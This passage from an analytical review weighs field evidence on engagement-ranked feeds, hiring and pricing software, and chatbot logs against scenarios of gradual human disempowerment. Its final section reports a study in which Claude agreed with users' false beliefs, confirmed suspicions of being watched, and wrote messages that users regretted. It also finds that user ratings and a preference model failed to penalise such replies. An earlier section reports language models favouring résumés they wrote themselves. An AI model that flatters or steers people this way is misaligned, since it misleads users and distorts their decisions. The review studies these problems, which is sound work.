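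The platforms also differ, as X has a reputation as a place for politics and its owners may want different things from its feed than Facebook's do. Nobody has yet run the switching-on experiment on Facebook, so the X result might not hold there.

The remaining explanation is that Facebook was not using its usual algorithm in late 2020. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed during the experiment, which Guess and colleagues did not report. These "break glass" measures aimed to slow the spread of viral content and increase the moderation of inflammatory posts, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*. The control group therefore had an unusually cautious feed for part of the study, and a chronological feed might have compared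 better with the usual one.

Bagchi and colleagues found in a separate Facebook dataset that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than usual between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. They conclude that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of the 40.9% difference between the two feeds. Their estimate is rough because it uses ratings of news outlets, whereas Guess and colleagues classified content by whether the people posting it had received repeated reports, and because the two studies cover periods that overlap only partly.

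The criticism is strong for the findings on untrustworthy content but weaker for those on political attitudes. The emergency measures might have hidden an effect of the normal algorithm on attitudes, but Bagchi and colleagues offer no direct evidence of one. Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged that another ranking system might have given different results.

People involved disagree about what Meta disclosed. According to Courthouse News, Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming about the measures. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its independent observer, said the researchers had not discussed the subject widely, although Facebook had announced the changes publicly. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that Meta helped shape the research questions, methods and design, though Meta said it could not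 restrict the findings.

The emergency measures matter more to the question of control than the dispute about them, because they show that Meta could change its ranking repeatedly within a few months. Bagchi and colleagues cite claims by Facebook employees that the company later withdrew the measures because it wanted growth. If so, Meta was able to keep the measures but had an incentive to drop them. Outsiders had much less power. The timing and exact effects of most of the changes are still not public, and platforms do not have to register such changes the way researchers register their experiments.

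### Is engagement a bad proxy or an unflattering preference?

Users might want the posts they click on but not like to admit it. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report. If behaviour shows what users want, engagement is a good proxy, and the poor ratings that participants gave political tweets in the Twitter audit are not evidence against it.

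*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) examined how users understand this gap. Americans aged 18 to 24 had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but did not engage with them significantly more. The researchers then interviewed 20 people who had engaged with low-quality news after giving it one coin or none. One had liked a conspiracy theory post, received many similar posts, and objected that the like had not been a request for more.

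The study can't show how common this gap is, because Kim and colleagues excluded people who didn't have one. Their threshold is also easy to meet. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts would give each post 1.25, so a single coin is weak evidence that someone wants to avoid a type of post.

In the interviews, participants built a feed for an imaginary person, and the sources they chose were more trustworthy than those in a feed ranked by engagement. Kim and colleagues used an imaginary person so that participants would feel less pressure to present themselves well. But this meant participants chose what they thought somebody else should see, and people often recommend things they wouldn't choose for themselves.

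The field experiments provide a better test of whether users want hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues removed most of these posts from view on X and found no significant fall in use. Use should have fallen if users secretly came for the hostility, or if it kept them there against their will, so the result fits poorly with both ideas. The evidence from political tweets suggests that engagement is a flawed measure of what users want from political content, but the slightly higher ratings for engagement-ranked tweets overall suggest that it is a tolerable measure elsewhere.

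Stated preferences are also a proxy. People may give the answer that makes them look good, and few will rate every post they see. Stated preferences also don't account for effects on other people, as shown by the timeline that kept attacks on the reader's opponents. A company that replaced clicks with surveys would serve its users' considered wishes better in some respects but could still make politics more hostile.

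On question 1, engagement diverged from what users said they wanted among political tweets but not among tweets overall, and the measured effects on hostility between parties were small or absent. On questions 2 to 4, researchers could detect these gaps and platforms could change their rankings quickly, but users rarely noticed the changes and outsiders could not make platforms keep the changes. On question 5, the X experiment suggests that an algorithm's influence can outlast its use, but no experiment has tested whether that influence becomes harder to reverse over time.

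## Field measurements of automated hiring and pricing

An employer may need a year or more to find out whether someone was a good hire, so hiring software relies on proxies that are available sooner, such as how closely an applicant resembles people the firm hired before, how likely the applicant is to succeed at interview, or a test score. Owners of pricing software don't have to wait, because they want profit and can measure it every day. Economists have studied both kinds of software in real markets.

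### Why employers can't easily check a hiring proxy

The target in hiring is later job performance, which an employer observes only for the people it hires. If it rejects everyone who scores below 70 on a test, it never finds out how someone who scored 65 would have performed, so it can't tell from its records whether the cut-off is too high. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the data contain outcomes ("labels") only for people selected in an earlier decision. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because each new group of employees has passed the same test.

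According to *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020), most commercial screening programs seem to use supervised learning. They find patterns that distinguished successful applicants in the past and look for them in new ones. The paper cites an audit of one program whose two strongest signs of a good applicant were being named Jared and having played lacrosse at high school. Neither makes anyone better at most jobs, but both may have been common among people the firm had favoured before.

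Developers also judge some systems by measures taken long before anyone starts work. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, describes a candidate search system that raised its click-through conversion rate by 17.29% in a test lasting nine working days. That is a large gain on the proxy, but it doesn't measure whether employers found better workers.

### Screening programs compared with recruiters

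Li and colleagues examined how software would have performed in place of human recruiters at a large American company. They had records of 88,666 applications from 2016 to 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, yet 90% of the interviews that followed didn't lead to a hire.

The researchers built two screening programs. The first used supervised learning to select the applicants with the best predicted chance of getting the job if interviewed. The second added a bonus for uncertainty in that prediction. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 20% that could plausibly be as high as 22%, and another has a predicted chance of 17% that could be as high as 27%. The first program ranks the 20% applicant higher, while the second ranks the 17% applicant higher because the firm knows less about people like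 them and would learn more from the interview.

| Who selects the interviewees | Interviewees who are eventually hired | Interviewees who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Supervised program | 32% | 4.2% |
| Program with a bonus for uncertainty | 27% | 24.3% |

Both programs did far better than the recruiters at finding people the firm would hire. The supervised program cut the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic by more than half, while the other program more than doubled it.

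The firm never interviewed many of the people the programs selected, so Li and colleagues used three methods to deal with selective labels.

1. They looked only at people the firm did interview. Those with high program scores were much more likely to get the job. How strongly recruiters favoured an applicant had almost no relationship with the outcome.
2. They gave more weight to interviewees of a kind that recruiters seldom chose. For example, suppose a program selects 100 applicants of type A and 100 of type B. Recruiters interviewed 50 of the As, of whom the firm hired 20%, and 10 of the Bs, of whom it hired 40%. The simple average over the 60 interviews is 23%, but the estimate for all 200 applicants is 30%. The hiring rates in the table for the two programs come from this kind of calculation.
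3. They compared strict recruiters with lenient ones, to whom the firm had assigned applications at random. If recruiters noticed useful things that were missing from the data, the few people who got past a strict recruiter should have done better. They did not.

The second method assumes that recruiters had no important information that the researchers lacked. This assumption is plausible because the recruiters never met the applicants, and the third method supports it.

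A more serious limitation is that the study defines a "good" applicant as one who received and accepted an offer. The firm decides who gets an offer, so a program can predict offers well by learning the interviewers' prejudices. Li and colleagues had job ratings and promotion records for only a small number of employees. The programs' scores matched these records better than the scores of a model trained to imitate recruiters, but the researchers call this evidence noisy. They also worked from old records, so no one was hired based on the programs' scores.

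The results suggest one way a hiring proxy could become harder to correct. A program that interviews only people who resemble past successes gathers little information about anyone else, so its mistakes about them can persist. The supervised program had this weakness even though the researchers kept updating it with new outcomes. The second program avoided it, although its hiring rate was about five percentage points lower. The problem therefore comes from a design choice that an employer can change.

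### Interviews conducted by AI

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested AI job interviews at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants who passed an initial screening to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and made every hiring decision, so the experiment tested how well AI gathers information about applicants, not how well it judges them.

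Job offers went to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group, a relative increase of 12%. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month.

Among applicants who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6% more likely to start the job and 6% more likely to still be employed after a month. If the AI group had received more offers only because the AI made weak applicants look good, its hires should have left sooner. The 2026 revision by Jabarian and Henkel also reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired. This is better evidence about the target than most hiring studies provide, although a month is short and productivity could be measured only for people who got the job.

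One possible explanation from the transcripts is that AI interviews covered more topics on average, and 42% of them met the researchers' standard for a comprehensive interview, compared with 39% of human ones. Recruiters also gave higher scores to applicants interviewed by the AI, mostly by giving medium scores instead of low ones. These scores are harder to interpret because recruiters in the human group scored interviews they had conducted themselves and may have applied a different standard.

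Applicants didn't seem to mind the AI. Of those who could choose, 78% chose it, although they had lower test scores on average than those who chose a person. Reports of gender discrimination were less common in the AI group (3.30%, compared with 5.98%). But 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of the interviews had technical problems. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, so the firm may have saved less time than it appears.

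All this evidence comes from one firm, one country and one type of job. The paper discloses that Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended.

An AI interview can also filter out applicants because some don't complete it. In one experiment in *Better Together* (2025), only 1,108 of the 4,323 applicants invited to an AI interview completed it. The completion rate was about the same in a second experiment, where the interview took 30 to 40 minutes. People who finish may want the job more or just have more free time. An employer who sees better candidates after adding such an interview therefore can't tell whether the interview provided more information about them or less interested applicants dropped out. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran the first experiment with a fixed group of candidates and varied only what recruiters saw about them.

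### Recommending jobs that people want or jobs they can get

Software also decides which vacancies job seekers see. Ranking vacancies by the chance of being hired may produce a list of jobs the person doesn't want, but if the ranking follows their preferences, they may not be able to get the jobs it recommends. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, compared these approaches in two experiments with the French public employment service, in March 2022 and June 2023. Each participant received ten recommendations from a randomly assigned algorithm.

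The two rankings had little in common. The vacancy with the best predicted chance of success ranked 2,027th on average by preference, and the vacancy that best matched a person's preferences ranked 4,403rd by predicted chance of success.

Bied and colleagues used a model of job search to work out what an ideal ranking would measure. If p is the chance that an application succeeds and a is the chance that the person applies, the value of showing someone a vacancy is proportional to:

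p × −ln(1 − a)

The second factor is larger for jobs that people would gain more from. Suppose a person has a 4% chance of applying for job A and a 1% chance of applying for job B, but applications succeed 2% of the time for A and 10% for B. A program that recommends the job the person is most likely to apply for would pick A. The formula gives A a value of about 0.0008 and B about 0.0010, so B is the better recommendation.

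In the first experiment, with 18,947 participants, the program that performed best kept the half of the vacancies with the better chance of success and then ranked them by preference. People clicked on 4.2% of the recommendations based on preferences alone. This program raised that rate by 0.64 percentage points and also received the highest ratings. In the second experiment, with 30,973 participants, two newer programs roughly doubled the application rate compared with the preference ranking. One predicted applications, and the other predicted hires, also using information about preferences and applications.

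People responded least to recommendations based on what they had said they wanted. But the preference ranking used a fixed formula that gave about two-thirds of its weight to occupation and skills, which may have been a poor summary of people's wishes. The result therefore doesn't show that clicks are a better guide than stated preferences in general.

The program that combined hires, preferences and applications came very close to the ideal ranking on the researchers' measure of welfare. The gap between proxy and target was therefore small, and it shrank as the designers improved the proxy, which is the opposite of what Christiano's scenario predicts. But this measure comes from the researchers' own model, and actual hires were too rare to confirm it. Only three hires came from the recommendations in the first experiment, and the second showed at most a weak sign of a difference.

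### Language models that prefer their own writing

Employers have also begun to use language models to assess résumés, while applicants use them to write résumés. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested whether models favour their own writing. The researchers took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common and had language models produce their own versions. They found evidence that models comparing otherwise equivalent résumés favoured their own versions over those by people or other models.

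This kind of bias rewards applicants for using the same AI tool as the employer, which has nothing to do with how well they would do the job. Employers can't easily notice it by reading the winning résumés, because those résumés may look good. The experiment measured the models' judgments, not employers' decisions, so it can't show how many people have lost an interview this way.

Audits of whole hiring systems can also miss problems. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies in a partly automated public employment system between 2017 and 2022. Overall, the system appeared to treat groups equally, but dividing the data by salary, age and combinations of groups revealed differences.

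### Fuel prices in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Stations didn't announce when they adopted it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred the adoption dates from the stations' prices. They looked for structural breaks, which are sudden and lasting changes in how a station sets prices, such as a jump in how many times a day it changes them. Most of the breaks they found occurred around the time the software became widely available.

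A station might adopt the software when it already expects higher profits, so simply comparing stations with and without it would be misleading. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters. These decisions make a local station more likely to adopt the software but should have little to do with conditions near the station.

In an early working paper, Assad and her co-authors found that adopting pricing software raised petrol stations' margins (price minus costs) by 9% where a station had local competitors. There was no such increase at stations without local competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did.

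If the software had raised margins only by helping stations predict demand or cut costs, stations without competitors and stations whose competitors hadn't adopted it should also have benefited. The results fit better with software that weakens competition, as the pricing algorithms in laboratory simulations did. They don't show how this happened. The software may have learned to avoid price wars, or its designers may have built in rules with the same effect. Mistakes in identifying which stations used the software are also possible.

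A 28% rise in margins raises prices by a much smaller percentage. If a station earned 8 cents on a litre that sold for €1.40, its margin would grow by about 2.2 cents, and drivers would pay about 1.6% more.

### Rents in the United States

The German stations could have weakened competition without sharing anything. When many competitors use the same supplier's software, the supplier may coordinate their prices. Clark and Ershov (2023) discuss this possibility in a summary of the fuel study also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, with the supplier as the hub and the firms that adopt its software as the spokes.

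The best-studied example is RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) assembled data on apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They searched press releases, archived industry surveys and social media profiles to identify which property managers used pricing software. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used it.

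The software could affect rents in two ways. It could help landlords respond faster to the market, which would lower rents in a recession and raise them in a recovery. Or it could recommend the rents that maximise the combined profits of all the landlords who use it. Both would raise rents in good times, so the researchers paid particular attention to the recession of 2008 to 2010. During that recession, buildings with the software charged lower rents than similar buildings in the same market and had fewer empty apartments, so some tenants benefited.

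Calder-Wang and Kim also found signs of coordination. In neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same software, those buildings charged higher rents and had more empty apartments, whereas faster responses alone should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. Buildings that used a competing company's software had no significant effect. However, higher local costs could produce the same pattern, so they built a model of how tenants in ten cities choose apartments. Their test favoured the assumption that landlords using the same software maximised their joint profit over the assumption that each maximised only its own.

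The model implies that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each affected apartment in 2019. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate the total for 4.2 million apartments at about $1.5 billion a year, although multiplying their figures gives about $1.3 billion. They stress that they did not observe anyone coordinating and make no claim about whether the law was broken.

In 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost much higher, at $70 a month per apartment and more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. The two estimates aren't independent. According to the Council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024), it took its figures for how tenants respond to rent from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper.

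Landlords gain from coordinating because tenants have less reason to leave when other buildings raise their rents too. If one building raises its rent by 1%, demand for its apartments falls by about 4.8%, but if all buildings do the same, demand falls by only about 1.9%. The Council assumed that for landlords who coordinate, the fall lies between these two figures and depends on how many apartments use the software. If a quarter of apartments use it, linear interpolation gives a fall of about 4.1%. Under a textbook pricing rule with constant costs, this would let those landlords charge about 5% more than if they competed. The result is sensitive to such assumptions, and the Council acknowledges that in reality tenants' responses would change as rents rose.

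PYMNTS published an argument, based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, that the effect of coordination between landlords should be small. When nearly all apartments are full, a landlord has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive competitor. Landlords therefore barely compete for those tenants and gain little by coordinating.

### RealPage's reply

RealPage (2024) called the reports about its software false and misleading, and said the software contributes to a healthier rental market. According to Multifamily Dive, the company also said landlords accepted its recommendations for new leases less than half the time. The attorney general of Washington, D.C., had claimed in a lawsuit that landlords followed the suggested rents more than 90% of the time. Each side had an interest in its figure, and they may have counted different things.

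The $25 estimate is the difference between full coordination and full competition in the model, so it may be too high if landlords often ignored the software. A low acceptance rate would cast less doubt on whether there was an effect, because the comparison between neighbourhoods used the rents that buildings actually charged.

RealPage added that it never advises landlords to keep apartments empty, and that its customers have fewer vacancies than the national average. But charging higher rents can leave apartments empty without any such advice. The national average is a weak comparison because RealPage's customers tend to run large, professionally managed buildings. Calder-Wang and Kim compared similar buildings in the same market and found that those using pricing software had fewer vacancies in the recession but more in the recovery.

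The strongest objection to the coordination claim is that landlords who share information might charge different rents even if each pursues only its own profit. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two explanations. Tenants who pay more are no better off if the cause is shared information rather than coordination.

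### A misread proxy or a conflict of interest

Hiring and pricing software can both do harm, but usually for different reasons. The company that Li and colleagues studied held ten interviews for every person it hired. If its managers learned that another way of screening found better candidates, they would have good reason to adopt it. The proxy worked badly for the company as well as the applicants, so better measurement would help both.

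A landlord whose software raises profits by weakening competition has no such reason to change it. More accurate data would not help the tenants, who bear the loss, and might leave them worse off. Cartels created this kind of conflict of interest long before software. The remedy has to come from competitors, customers or the law. American courts have since dealt with cases against RealPage.

The distinction is not perfect. An employer that cared only about filling jobs would prefer the supervised program, which had the highest hiring rate, and would have no reason of its own to worry that it chose so few Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews. Such applicants' interests also conflict with the employer's, and some have sued over hiring software.

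Pricing is also relevant to Christiano's argument, in which profit is one of the proxies. When two petrol stations earn 28% higher margins from the same fuel, profit rises without any clear gain to drivers. But this is a failure of competition, and the stations' owners can still switch the software off. It is much stronger evidence that proxies and targets diverge than that people are losing control.

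On question 1, the evidence for a gap is strong in fuel pricing, suggestive in rents and mixed in hiring, where software often did better than recruiters. On questions 2 to 4, researchers with good data could detect these gaps and owners could change the software, but rejected applicants, drivers and tenants could do little to detect the gaps or change the software. On question 5, selective labels could make hiring errors persist, and coordination may strengthen as more landlords adopt the same software. No study measured whether either system became harder to abandon.

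## Chat logs: what people hand over to an assistant

Chatbot users can hand over decisions about their own lives, such as whether to leave a partner or what to write to a parent, whereas hiring and pricing software makes decisions that affect other people. Experiments show how flattering advice can affect people when researchers ask them to discuss a conflict, but they don't measure how often people seek such advice unprompted. Chatbot companies can study this using their conversation records.

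Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma also led the 2023 study of sycophancy.

### Beliefs, values and actions

The study measures situational disempowerment, which has three forms. Sharma and colleagues explain them with the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. This person might hold a false belief because a chatbot convinced them that the area is degraded scrubland when it is home to endangered species. They might know the facts but give in to pressure to put economic needs first, a judgment that doesn't reflect their own values. Or they might want to protect the forest but, short of time, ask a chatbot to write their public comment and submit one that misstates their position.

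In the last case, the person could still have written the comment, so the definition concerns what happens to people rather than what they are able to do. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered in this sense. In Christiano's scenario, lost skills do matter, because they leave people dependent and unable to take the work back.

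A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about their illness. That control creates the potential for harm, but harm occurs only if the doctor acts against the patient's interests. The ratings for false beliefs depend mainly on what Claude wrote, whereas those for values and actions depend heavily on how much the user delegated. A user who repeatedly asked for moral guidance could therefore receive a high rating even if the guidance was good.

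### Rating conversations that nobody reads

The researchers used Clio, an Anthropic tool that uses language models to analyse conversations so that staff don't have to read them.

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or about 7%.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each form of disempowerment potential. It also rated four "amplifying factors": the user's vulnerability, attachment to the chatbot, reliance on it and tendency to treat it as an authority. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it looked for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred.
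3. Opus described the behaviour in each conversation, and the tool grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group. The researchers saw the totals and the summaries.

To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, giving 350 ratings in all. Opus gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is respectable for such subjective categories, but rare events need a stricter test. Opus gave about 1,100 of the 1.5 million conversations a severe rating for false beliefs. If it had wrongly given that rating to 1 in 200 of the conversations that passed the first step, about 550 of the 1,100 would be mistakes. A check on 50 conversations can't rule this out. The method also missed cases. In a separate test, the first step discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma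 and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

### How common it was

The table gives the rates in Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments that are not the user's own | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions that don't fit the user's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

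Signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe reliance, where a user seemed unable to get through the day without the chatbot, appeared in about 1 in 2,500. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential was more common in conversations where any of the four amplifying factors was more severe.

Rates varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some form, according to the paper, although the figure in Anthropic's chart is nearer 9.5%. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The overall rate therefore depends on what people use Claude for, and would rise if programmers moved to another product, even if the remaining users' behaviour didn't change.

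Even at the low rate found for Claude (0.076%), a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues consider the assumed volume conservative, because ChatGPT alone has more than 800 million weekly users. The assumed rate is less certain, since other chatbots behave differently and attract different users. The 76,000 conversations may also involve fewer than 76,000 people, since one person can have more than one of them.

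### What users asked for

False beliefs seemed to come mostly from Claude agreeing with users and seldom from Claude inventing things. In some severe cases, users suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. In others, it agreed that users were prophets or divine beings. But the most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. In most of these conversations, the potential for false beliefs increased as the conversation went on.

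When users delegated value judgments, they often asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude judged the character of their partners and relatives, calling them "toxic" or "narcissistic". When they delegated actions, they often asked for complete messages to send. For one group of users, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word, with emojis and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying, and the users came back for the next message. Users usually asked for this help themselves and rarely pushed back.

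These descriptions are less reliable than the rates. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (August 2026) warns that the tool's summaries sometimes give the worst reading of a conversation, partly because its instructions slightly favour descriptions of harmful behaviour. A summary can describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy", for example. The appendix therefore advises against using summaries to estimate how common a harm is. Sharma and colleagues took one of the precautions it recommends, rating conversations before grouping them, but they used the summaries to rank the causes of false beliefs. The examples are good evidence of what can happen, but weaker evidence that agreement is the main cause.

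### When potential became harm

Signs that disempowerment had occurred were rarer. Users appeared to adopt a false belief because of Claude in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in the sample. In another 0.018%, or about 270, they appeared to act against their own values. Some of those who adopted false beliefs ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most kept their beliefs. Others sent messages Claude had written and regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases involving value judgments.

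The researchers consider these figures a likely lower bound, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never return to say so. But the figures rest entirely on what users wrote, and nobody checked whether a relationship had really ended or whether ending it was a mistake. The rules for counting regretted actions were fairly strict, since users had to connect both the action and the regret to Claude. The evidence for Claude's influence on false beliefs is weaker, because users who adopted one may already have been close to believing it.

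### The rise from 2024 to 2025

To study the trend over time, the researchers used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary conversations. They sampled 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply from around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The share with signs of actual false beliefs reached about 1% in August 2025 and then fell partway back.

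People choose which conversations to rate, and the ones they rate aren't typical. By November 2025, about 5% of rated conversations had mild potential for false beliefs, roughly three times the rate in ordinary conversations a month later. The trend could therefore reflect a change in who gives feedback or why they give it. For example, if Claude makes fewer coding errors, programmers have less to complain about, and personal conversations make up more of the sample. The share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, which is consistent with this explanation, but users may also just like the newer models more.

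A shift in subjects can't fully explain the increase, because the rates also rose within the subjects with the most disempowerment potential. The release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came at about the time of the sharp increase, but it can't fully explain the rise either, because the rates kept climbing gradually for months. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Anthropic reports that each generation of its models has been less sycophantic than the last. The rates could have risen even as sycophancy fell if people increasingly brought Claude the kinds of question on which agreement does the most damage.

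But a change of model can make a large difference. *DelusionEval* (2026) compares chatbots using conversations from 18 people. OpenAI's GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour 18.4 percentage points more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and the difference remained when the researchers left out any one person. The study is small and covers another company's chatbots, so it can't explain the rise in Claude's figures, but it shows that newer models are not always safer in this respect.

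### Do users prefer it?

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential positively more often than the average of 79.8%. This was true of all three forms of disempowerment and consistent across subjects. Training a chatbot directly on these ratings might reward the behaviour, as happened with simulated users in the laboratory.

Timing could explain part of the difference. The researchers compared these conversations, which were more common in later months, with the average for the whole period. Users rated everything more highly in those months, which could raise these conversations' share of positive ratings by up to about four percentage points even if users had no preference for them. Each rating also covers the conversation up to that point, and nobody knows how the user would have rated a different reply.

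People may also want to defer. Someone exhausted after a breakup might ask for a complete message and still be glad of it a year later. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a robust desire to defer, and that deference isn't necessarily harmful. Their measures of values and actions partly record how much a user delegates, so people who like delegating could produce high ratings for both potential and satisfaction without being harmed.

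Ratings fell below average when users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. The researchers identified these cases by looking for regret, so the low ratings are weak evidence that people dislike the results once they experience them. The ratings from users who adopted false beliefs are more informative. They stayed above average because people who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain.

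Companies don't usually train on raw ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used Claude to write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, then selected the 360 most likely to produce one. They generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, used Opus to judge which replies were disempowering, and had the preference model choose the best reply from sets of increasing size.

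Choosing from larger sets of replies with Anthropic's preference model neither increased nor reduced disempowering replies substantially. The model sometimes chose a disempowering reply when a better one was available. If half of the possible replies were disempowering, a model that always avoided them would choose one from a set of eight only when all eight were disempowering, which happens about 0.4% of the time. Anthropic's model behaved much more like one that gave disempowerment no weight, which would choose a disempowering reply half the time, however large the set.

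This supports Christiano's scenario less strongly than the ratings alone would, because stronger optimisation did not make the problem much worse. But it didn't solve the problem either, and an average near indifference could hide opposite preferences in different kinds of conversation. The conversations were artificial, and the judgments were noisy. Opus sometimes classified two replies with the same advice differently because one had added a phrase like "but you know best".

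### Other evidence on reliance

Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic when they wrote *Who's in Charge?*, and the company owns the data and chose what to release. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* and so have an intellectual interest in finding evidence for it. The results are not especially flattering to Anthropic, and the paper appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The researchers published their instructions to the classifiers so that others could repeat the analysis on other chatbots, but outsiders can't repeat it on the original conversations.

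In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of its usage data. It could review their work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and details that might help people misuse Claude, but otherwise had no say in the findings. One group, at Stanford University, examined about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic reports that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. But they set the direction themselves in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word.

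The Stanford result shows why delegation and disempowerment need separate measures. More than half of its conversations involved handing over something important, but only about 1 in 6,000 in the earlier study had severe potential for actions against the user's values. The studies covered different months and used different definitions, so the figures can't be combined. Both relied on Claude to interpret the conversations, and the outside researchers never saw them.

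Public collections of conversations offer a more independent but cruder check. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that WildChat, one such collection, roughly indicated which kinds of misbehaviour were more common in OpenAI's products, though OpenAI's own recent data gave better estimates. Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

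None of these logs follows the same people over time, so they cannot show whether a person's reliance grows. Randomised trials can, and Sharma and colleagues cite two from 2025, by Kirk and others and by Luettgau and others, that found no discernible long-term benefit to psychological or social well-being from sustained use of AI. This is not evidence of harm, but it suggests that high ratings are a poor guide to whether advice helps. The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues also followed the same people, but it lasted three weeks, which is too short to show whether reliance keeps growing.

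### From individual cases to a collective loss

Sharma and colleagues suggest that repeated cases could compound over a person's life. Someone who ends a friendship because of a false belief has one fewer friend to correct the next false belief. After years of such decisions, they might live in circumstances that don't reflect what they value, perhaps without realising it. This is plausible, but the study examined each conversation separately, so it provides no evidence of it.

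They also describe a route to gradual disempowerment. People will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they have to compete with fully autonomous AI. If these teams outperform people who work alone, and the people in them have largely stopped using their own judgment, more and more economic and cultural work would express values that the people doing it don't hold. Competition would spread the problem even if each person could stop delegating at any time, because those who stopped would fall behind.

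Nobody has observed a link between what individuals hand over to an assistant and competitive advantage. Showing one would require evidence that teams that hand over decisions produce work that departs systematically from people's values, and that these teams displace others. The study offers little support for either. Most of the potential for disempowerment it found was in conversations about private life. Someone who sends a former partner a message written by an assistant may regret it, and the message can do damage, but it doesn't give the sender an advantage over people who write their own. Software development had some of the lowest rates. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a separate analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, found that people still made most of the decisions about what to do.

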